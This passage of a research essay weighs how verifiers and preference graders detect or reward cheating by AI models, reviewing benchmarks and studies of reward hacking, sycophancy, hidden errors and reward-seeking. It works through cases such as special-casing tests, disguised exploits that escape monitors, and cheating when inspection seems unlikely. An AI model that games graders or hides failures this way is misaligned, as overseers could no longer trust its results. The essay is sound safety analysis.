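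*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how well judges catch cheating that models came up with themselves. Its tests contradict the task description, so any attempt that passes is a cheat. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, caught 86–89% of 193 passing attempts at short programming problems. On 2,371 passing attempts at problems that span several files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

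Honest work never passes these tests, so with the earlier exploit pass rate of 95%, a 2-point penalty would deter cheating at a detection rate of 47.5%, ignoring false alarms. On the larger problems, Opus 4 exceeds that rate and Sonnet 4 is close to it. If a recognized exploit only lost its reward, neither judge would catch enough exploits to deter cheating, even on the short problems.

In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings. The faulty test required the old name to take priority when both were present. The agent wrote code that satisfied the test and defended it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

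Judges do better when the task leaves little room for such excuses. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a GPT-5 judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in solutions to programming-contest problems when the specifications were unambiguous. But models rarely cheated on those problems, so this finding rests on few cases.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label the runs. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of them. The study then collected human labels, mainly for cases chosen because they were difficult. Of the 25 cases with clear human labels, each judge matched the human on 19. The judges agreed on 23 of the 25, and matched the human on 18 of those. They are presumably more accurate on ordinary runs, but they shared some errors that a second judge would not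 have caught.

### What the grader is shown

A rater who sees only the model's closing message will miss most coding exploits unless the model admits to them. The code changes show special-casing, as well as edited tests if the test files are included, but some exploits don't show in the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that frontier models typically start with an honest attempt and, when it stalls, search the repository's version history for a later commit that may contain the solution. A patch copied from that commit can be identical to an honest fix, so a rater who reads only the patch would give it full marks, just as the tests do. A rater with the tool log could see the search.

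Even the full log may not be enough for a judge to detect cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model judge the task description, the trajectory and the outcome, but withheld the grader's own records, including events on the machine that hosted the task. On a small sample from 26 tasks, the judge was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploits and accused 62.5% of the honest runs. According to the paper, the transcript shows what an agent attempted, while other records show whether the attempt affected the score. A penalty based on these verdicts would penalize honest runs at a higher rate than exploits, making the exploits relatively more attractive.

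Longer logs also make judging harder. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and general-purpose model judges on choosing between pairs of trajectories that included every tool call and its output. Every type of grader tested got sharply worse on long trajectories. Showing the grader everything can therefore make an exploit harder to catch, since the evidence may be one command among hundreds.

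### What reward models have learned to penalize

Most of these results concern general-purpose models instructed to look for cheating. A reward model trained on preferences gets no such instruction, and there is little direct evidence of how it scores coding exploits. No published study appears to have measured whether reward models rank a solution that tampers with the tests below an honest attempt that fails them.

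The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who built 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a version containing one deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing reasoning step. In the law and compliance pairs, the two versions are nearly the same length, so length is a weak clue to which is better. On the test portion of the dataset, the eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. They usually penalized flaws visible in the text, but none of the pairs involves tampering with tests.

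One category is closer to the case of an honest failure report. Its flawed answers leave out the original's caveats, and the reward model GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the original in only 21% of these pairs. Others did much better, preferring the original in up to 77%. Because an honest failure report is partly a caveat, a reward model with GRM-Llama-3.2's bias might prefer a closing message that doesn't mention the two failing tests.

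Reward models may also judge code poorly in general. Liu and colleagues ran the same eight models on the hard portion of RM-Bench. On its coding questions, the models scored the better answer higher in 25% to 52% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that often scores the worse of two programs higher is unlikely to penalize special-casing reliably.

Ordinary preference data may contain few examples of cheating by agents. Wang and colleagues note that widely used reward-model benchmarks, including RM-Bench, test reward models on single responses without tool calls or execution results. *ToolRM* (2025) describes the lack of reliable reward models for tool use as a core limitation, and training one required a specially built set of 30,000 preference pairs. Benchmarks and open datasets are only indirect evidence, because leading developers do not publish most of their preference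 data.

*SWE-RM* (2025) presents a specialized reward model that grades coding agents' trajectories without running tests. Using it in reinforcement learning raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points over test-based feedback. This gain in ability doesn't show that the reward model penalizes exploits. If developers label the training trajectories for such a model by test results, it could learn to reward exploits that pass the tests.

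The pairs Wang and colleagues assembled include some dishonest behavior. Their criteria give the lowest score to agents that claim to have used a tool without calling it, or that report facts the tool's output contradicts. The rejected examples also include trajectories in which the agent gave up too early. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize false reports of test results, but it could also learn to penalize some honest failures.

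If examples of agentic cheating are scarce, the thesis depends on reward models generalizing from other kinds of misconduct. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they do this only to a limited extent. They fine-tuned each reward model on labeled flaws from legal and compliance answers, mixed with five times as many ordinary preference pairs. They then tested it on general questions where a polished answer hides an error, a category absent from the labeled flaws. Six of the eight models improved by about one percentage point or less, and the largest gain was about 5 points.

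Labeling the exploit itself may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers identified the patterns that a model had learned to exploit and retrained the reward model on them. The model trained against the new version still learned to hack it. The two reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6% on a standard test set, so their accuracy didn't indicate how well either would resist hacking during training. The researchers did suppress the patterns with separate penalties updated during training, but this method can act on an exploit only after it appears in the model's responses.

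## The reply that preference graders are gamed too

A rater who would reject an edited test file can still fall for a confident tone, a compliment or a missing error message. On this view, preference training changes which exploits are rewarded but doesn't necessarily reduce cheating. It favors responses that please the judge instead of code that passes tests without solving the problem, so a model might leave the tests alone and still pad its answers, flatter its users or hide its mistakes.

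### Why some developers turned to verifiers

The history of RLVR gives this view some support. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, with rules that checked its answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it avoided learned reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning and take extra resources to retrain. DeepSeek did use preference reward models for R1 itself, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that more steps with these models could lead to reward hacking.

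*Tulu 3* gives other reasons. It presents RLVR as a simpler form of earlier methods that teach a model from its own correct solutions. The objection it gives to adding a reward model's scores is that they are noisy, not that they can be gamed.

Verifiers are arguably harder to game than reward models. An answer matcher for a math problem accepts one value, so a confident tone in the working doesn't change the result. A reward model scores any text, including kinds that raters never compared, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest.

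But models have gamed simple programs too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists two older cases. In one, a boat in a video game circled to hit the same target repeatedly because this earned points. In the other, a model learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing barely readable summaries.

The Tülu team also saw what it calls overoptimization under verifiers. When it weakened the KL penalty, the models' average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but these models tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The final version scored 87.6%, up from 84.3% before RLVR. Because math accuracy rose, the damage looks more like a loss of other skills than gaming of the math verifier. The team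 reports a separate case of overoptimization on instructions with checkable constraints.

How well a verifier resists gaming also depends on what the model can access. R1-Zero answered in text, without tools, so it could not open or edit any tests, as a coding agent often can. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that models learn to game reward models, but weaker evidence about verifiers that rely on files the model can change.

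### Overoptimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this gaming grows as training proceeds. They needed the true quality of far more responses than people could rate, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then, with enough optimization, fell.

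They plotted the gold score against a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They studied two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The change in gold score then follows

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and a larger b means its errors do more harm as the distance grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond its zero point on either curve, the model scores worse on the gold standard than it did before training, even if its proxy score is still rising.

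Selection explains part of this. If a proxy's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of a high-scoring response's lead over the mean is error. That slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. Quality falls only if optimization reaches responses that are unlike those in the comparison data and that score higher as they get worse. Length is a familiar example. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a language model wrote long answers of lower quality after training against a reward model that had learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

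Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparison data reduced the problem. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a model reached at a given distance, so in their setting it worked much like stopping the training early. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in direct preference optimization and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

The curves come from 2022 experiments that used a model instead of human judges and ordinary instructions rather than agentic coding. They are good evidence that optimization finds a learned grader's errors, but they don't show which errors a given grader has. A reward model could give too much credit for length and still reliably penalize edited tests.

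### When a rater sees only part of the work

Some errors start with the raters, before anyone fits a reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who reason sensibly but see only part of what happened. In its theory, a rater forms a belief about what happened from these partial observations and judges the trajectory by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the model to maximize apparent value, which can differ from true value.

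One of their examples is an agent that must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs any error, or add a command that discards error messages. Suppose the drivers are already installed. A failed CUDA installation loses the agent 5 points, and hiding the failure loses it 1 more because the rater dislikes concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have never tried or to have hidden a failure.

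| What happened | True value | What the log shows about CUDA | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed and the agent logged the error | −5 | an error | −5 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid the error | −6 | nothing | −3 |
| The agent never tried | 0 | nothing | −3 |

The rater estimates the value of a silent log as 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3. A hidden failure therefore looks 2 points better than a logged one, although it is actually 1 point worse. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater would prefer the hidden failure about 88% of the time. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so RLHF favors suppressing them.

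If p is the rater's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, and r is the penalty for hiding one, suppression pays when p × (5 + r) is less than 5, or

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With a penalty of 1, hiding errors would benefit the agent unless the rater was more than 83% sure of cheating. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents under various penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents' behavior switched where the formula predicts.

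Making the rater more suspicious solves only part of the problem. At 90% suspicion, the rater values a silent log at −5.4, so hiding an error no longer pays off. But an agent that sensibly never tried the installation leaves the same silent log. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers. Training then makes the agent attempt the installation anyway, with errors logged, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a silent log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a real loss so that the rater underestimates the agent less. They use "deceptive inflation" for gaining approval by making the rater overestimate the agent more.

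The paper proves that at least one of the two occurs whenever the strategy that looks best differs from the one that is best. For any strategy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. Replacing the truly best strategy with the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows, which means overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

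A rater who is too trusting can even reward an agent for doing nothing. In another example, the agent can choose whether to install NumPy, a Python library, and the log is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. Success is worth 5 points, so a rater who is 90% confident that an empty log means success values that log at 4.5 points. An agent that tries to install NumPy has a 50% chance of failing visibly, so it learns in training to skip the installation.

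A verifier that checked whether CUDA runs would return 0 for all three cases in the table, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding the error or by reporting it. A rater who judges by appearances can give the agent a reason to hide it, which supports the claim that verifiers resist gaming better.

In theory, raters could do better. If an agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid its errors, silence would mean failure every time, and a rater who knew this would score it at −6. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are equal on average if the rater knows the agent's strategy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. Real raters know much less, though they could learn from audits of complete logs when to distrust silence.

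Lang and colleagues also tried a form of RLHF that accounts for the rater's limited view. They tested it on four cases where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal strategy. It found the best strategy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to determine the value of every outcome. The method also needs an exact description of what raters believe when they see each log, which developers don't have.

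### Flattery in plain sight

With sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, a rater can see the compliment and may reward it for that reason. The thesis is that preference training often penalizes exploits its graders can see, but graders must also disapprove of an exploit to penalize it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose in a dataset of human comparisons. In other tests, people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception over a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that, in the tests with people, the researchers had explicitly instructed the model to deceive.

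The best-known case in a product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI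 had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The episode shows that optimizing for users' approval can make a model worse in ways that ordinary testing misses. It is less clear evidence against preference training in general. By OpenAI's account, the user ratings weakened another reward signal that had been limiting the flattery, and the company did not say how much of that signal came from preference reward models. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from paid annotators' comparisons, because annotators follow written guidelines, while users have no instructions to mark down a compliment they enjoy.

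### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether training against human-like graders makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model picks one of two answers and argues for it. In APPS, the model writes a Python program for a problem that comes with 34 tests on average.

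For each task, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for QuALITY. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study, and the general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

The QuALITY judges were 35 freelancers who had three minutes per answer. The APPS judges were 10 students with Python experience who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

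| Training reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The two middle columns give the judges' false-positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. These rates rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS, as the paper's summary reports. The share of correct answers barely changed.

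Lower effort doesn't explain the difference, because the student judges spent slightly longer on programs from after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten still made more errors on these programs, although with so few judges the result is only just statistically significant.

The judges' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. On QuALITY, the trained model invented authoritative-looking statistics and argued consistently for its choice, while the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on running a few tests. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer organization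 made its mistake easy to find.

The APPS result comes from training on an outcome-only reward from a weak verifier, not on a preference grader. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming, so they gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They designed this reward to resemble their human judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges. Full correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

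This part of the experiment fits the claim about outcome-only rewards, because the verifier rewarded wrong programs that happened to pass, but it weakens the claim about raters. Judges who could read the code and had ten minutes to check it caught about 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% after, so a detection rate measured before training can overstate how well a grader will deter cheating. The wrong programs may not have been deliberate exploits, and training did not reward readable code, which would have helped the judges.

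In a further run, the reward required correct answers on QuALITY and code that passed every official test on APPS. Correctness improved. The judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards, and the students' confidence became better calibrated. On QuALITY, judges more often marked themselves unsure because this reward did not encourage the model to write convincing arguments.

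### The QuALITY result under re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe serious flaws they found while trying to build on the QuALITY experiment. They first noticed that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The checkpoint Wen and colleagues published from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

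The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, so the model usually lacked the part it needed. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never presents this as part of the design. The model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't either, so persuasive writing was the main thing training could improve.

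Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

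They also ran a version with the new model and prompts, but again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But this version did not show reward hacking, which they define in this test as accuracy falling while reward rises. The change of model or prompts must therefore have helped remove the original pattern, although their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern, because a model could become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50%.

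The rerun covers one of the three settings and doesn't include human judges. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same flaws to affect it. For APPS, they checked the data but did no new training. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they exceeded the length limit. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which they suggest may have encouraged dense code that is harder for people to read. No replication has therefore contradicted the 18.3-point rise, but the cause of the unreadable programs is uncertain.

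The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still considered the misleading behavior unintended. They withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They defended the shortened stories by saying that common training software truncates inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

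The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The human judges in the same study had the passage for three minutes and could check at least some claims, while the reward model could check none. It was closer to the rater in Lang and colleagues' theory, who sees an incomplete log and has to guess the rest. On this reading, the QuALITY experiment is evidence of what happens when a grader lacks the information it needs to judge, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

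Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed products, but through optimization for users' reactions rather than annotators' judgments. The GPT-4o update fits that description. Fluri has since joined a broader criticism of the field by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI systems need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

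### Whether flattery and test tampering are the same failure

A defender of the thesis can accept most of this evidence, because models could game both kinds of grader and still learn different exploits from each. The thesis compares how the two kinds of training treat exploits such as special-cased tests, and a preference grader that rewards flattery may still penalize those exploits heavily.

The working-days task illustrates the point. Suppose that a reward model scores the honest failure 1.39 points above the visible special-casing, as in the earlier example, and adds 1 point to any response that praises the user. If the special-casing starts at 0, the scores are:

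| Attempt | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| Visible special-casing | 0 | 1 |

Training against this reward model would produce flattery, but the reward model would still score the honest failure 1.39 points above the special-casing. Honest and dishonest attempts can both include praise, so it doesn't change the gap between their scores. The same holds for length, confident phrasing and neat formatting. These features would favor cheating only if they raised the score of a cheat more than the score of honest work.

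The two failures might still be connected inside the model. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits that began with political flattery. The researchers then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials, while a model without this training never did. The series also included tampering with a checklist, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. Wen and colleagues also object that Denison's team designed the rewards to be hacked.

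Concealment is a stronger objection to the thesis, because it helps cheats more than honest attempts. In the CUDA example, the agent gains by hiding an error only when it has failed. The misleading comment in the working-days task helps the disguised exploit in the same way. If a rater reads only the model's message, the model could also gain approval for a special-cased function by falsely claiming that all six tests pass because the weekend logic now works. An honest attempt that leaves two tests failing could not make that claim and remain honest.

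## The reply that chat training hides shortcuts instead of removing them

If people see less cheating after chat training, the model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may still take them where nobody notices. Shortcuts could survive in three ways. Penalties may suppress only the exploits that graders recognize. Good conduct learned in conversation may not carry over to agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. A model may also learn what graders reward and behave well only to get that reward.

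### Exploits that the grader misses

The detection threshold worked out earlier treats all exploits alike, but a model can usually cheat in several ways, and a grader recognizes some more often than others. Suppose that on the same hard task, a pass earns 1 point and a recognized exploit loses 2 points. The grader recognizes special-casing 90% of the time, but the disguised exploit, with its tuned "weekend correction", only 10% of the time.

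| Strategy | Pass rate | Recognized as cheating | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10% | never | 0.10 |
| Visible special-casing | 95% | 90% | 0.95 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.85 |
| Disguised exploit | 95% | 10% | 0.95 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.75 |

Training discourages special-casing, which earns less than honest work, and reinforces the disguised exploit, which earns more. If the two exploits are equally common, the grader recognizes half of all cheating. That is above the 42.5% threshold, so a developer who looked only at the average detection rate would wrongly expect cheating to disappear.

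Disguised exploits can grow even if they are very rare at first. Suppose, as before, that 2% of a model's attempts are exploits, that the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and that the model can only choose between strategies. One attempt in 25,000 is a disguised exploit, and the rest of the 2% are visible. At the optimum, the visible exploits almost disappear, while the disguised ones grow to about 2.6% of attempts. The share of attempts that the grader flags falls by 85%, from 1.8% to about 0.3%, although the true rate of cheating rises. If the KL penalty's weight were halved, disguised exploits would make up about 95% of attempts.

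For this to happen, the model must treat the two exploits as separate strategies, but it doesn't have to hide anything on purpose. Both exploits fit the code to the tests instead of solving the problem, so penalizing one might also make the other less likely. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn against relying on that effect, because automated monitors that work early in training may fail to detect cheating later.

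### Good conduct that stays in conversation

Chat training also can't penalize an exploit that the model has no chance to try. A rater who compares answers to everyday questions never sees an edited test file. Whether the model leaves test files alone then depends on how far it generalizes from those conversations.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on good answers undoes earlier training on bad ones. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly.

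The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. Misaligned answers became about ten times as common, reaching 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Mixing the insecure code with the chat examples left far more misbehavior than training on the chat examples afterwards. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction and less than 0.4% without it. By this measure, later chat training removed most of the misbehavior and confined the rest to prompts resembling the bad data. The comparison with RLVR is loose, because the models learned from demonstrations and the insecure code did not exploit a grader.

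Dubiński and colleagues point to a closer precedent, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, a model learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training. After the researchers applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests, but its misaligned behavior persisted on agentic tasks.

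Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reversed the order and asked whether a good character would stop a model from learning to cheat. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, one of which forbids gaming evaluations. This character training used documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, and finally reinforcement learning in which a judge model scored how well answers followed the constitution. They then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating and tested them on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating.

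The original gpt-oss-20b went from cheating on 3% of the short programming problems to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. In some runs, the researchers mixed constitution questions into about a quarter of each training step and had the judge reward good answers, but this did not reduce the cheating.

The character training did reduce cheating on single-turn tasks that announce a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". On these tasks, the character-trained models cheated less than the original model before the coding stage, and about half as often after both had learned to cheat at coding. But on ImpossibleBench's larger software problems, they cheated about as often as the original model from the start. The constitution questions were also single-turn, so good conduct carried over to similar tasks but not to agentic coding.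 Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding the constitution in agentic tasks, or in larger amounts, might work better.

They also gave transcripts of the cheating to three Claude monitors, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest transcripts. On the larger problems, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. On the short problems, the monitors caught most cheats by either kind of model, except that the weakest monitor missed more of the character-trained models' cheats when it wasn't given the reasoning.

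According to Khursheed and colleagues, the character-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. The models need not have disguised their cheating for this to happen. If character training deterred only the more blatant cheats, the remaining ones would be harder to catch on average, much as in the calculation above. The experiment used one small model, and every coding environment in the training was open to cheating, which is harsher than ordinary RLVR.

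Colognese and Ward (2026), whose work Khursheed and colleagues summarize, gave models characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral, and then rewarded them for cheating. The anti-cheating models that learned to cheat anyway were more likely to leave the cheat out of their written reasoning. They also did more motivated reasoning, arguing toward a conclusion they already favored.

Khursheed's team saw motivated reasoning when they rewarded models for answering harmful requests reworded as math problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. They still referred to the rules but no longer obeyed them. A monitor that could read the reasoning could look for such arguments.

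Tests of a model's character may miss a cheating habit altogether. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) trained two open models on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The models later cheated in new kinds of environments but showed essentially no undesired behavior on evaluations of character and personality.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers said they would grade its work and made a grader visible in its environment.

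### Behaving well for the grader's sake

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In the working-days task, one model might avoid special-casing because the user needs a working function, and another because it expects a rater to read the code. Both submit honest work and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor one motive over the other.

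The two models diverge when inspection becomes uncertain. If somebody inspects the code with probability q and recognizes special-casing 90% of the time, special-casing earns

0.95 − q × 0.9 × 2

on average. This is more than honest work's 0.10 when q is below about 47%. A model that maximized expected reward would therefore try an honest repair when it thought inspection likely and special-case the tests when it did not. Real models may not calculate in this way, but any model that behaves well only because it expects a grader has less reason to do so without one.

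In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented news articles, memos and academic papers that presented the grader's preferences as fact, with about 4,600 documents for each preference. They did not just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognize a test. None of the documents described AI models acting on these preferences, since a model might have imitated them.

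Instilling a single belief would give an ambiguous result. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred a feature f and the other party preferred its opposite, while the second copy's documents reversed the two. The difference between the copies is the measure of reward-seeking:

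gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other party prefers it

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the other party, and 0 for one that ignored both.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other coding tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which they attribute to its weak training.

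They then studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing tasks at all costs. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

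| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to that 87% rate before it learned from any documents, and it mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the earlier checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

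The researchers found a similar trend with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain on two others, one of them agentic coding. They don't know why, but models may have recalled the documents less often in those tests.

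Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RLVR until they edited test files to pass. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in Khursheed's study, and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training had apparently taught the models more than that one exploit.

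The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they show what outcome training can add to a model but not what chat training hides. They also all come from a single run. Reward-seeking is not limited to verifiers, either. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader and suggest that a model trained with RLHF may be most aware of its grader in conversation. Chat training could therefore give a reward-seeking model one more grader to satisfy.

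### One model before and after alignment training

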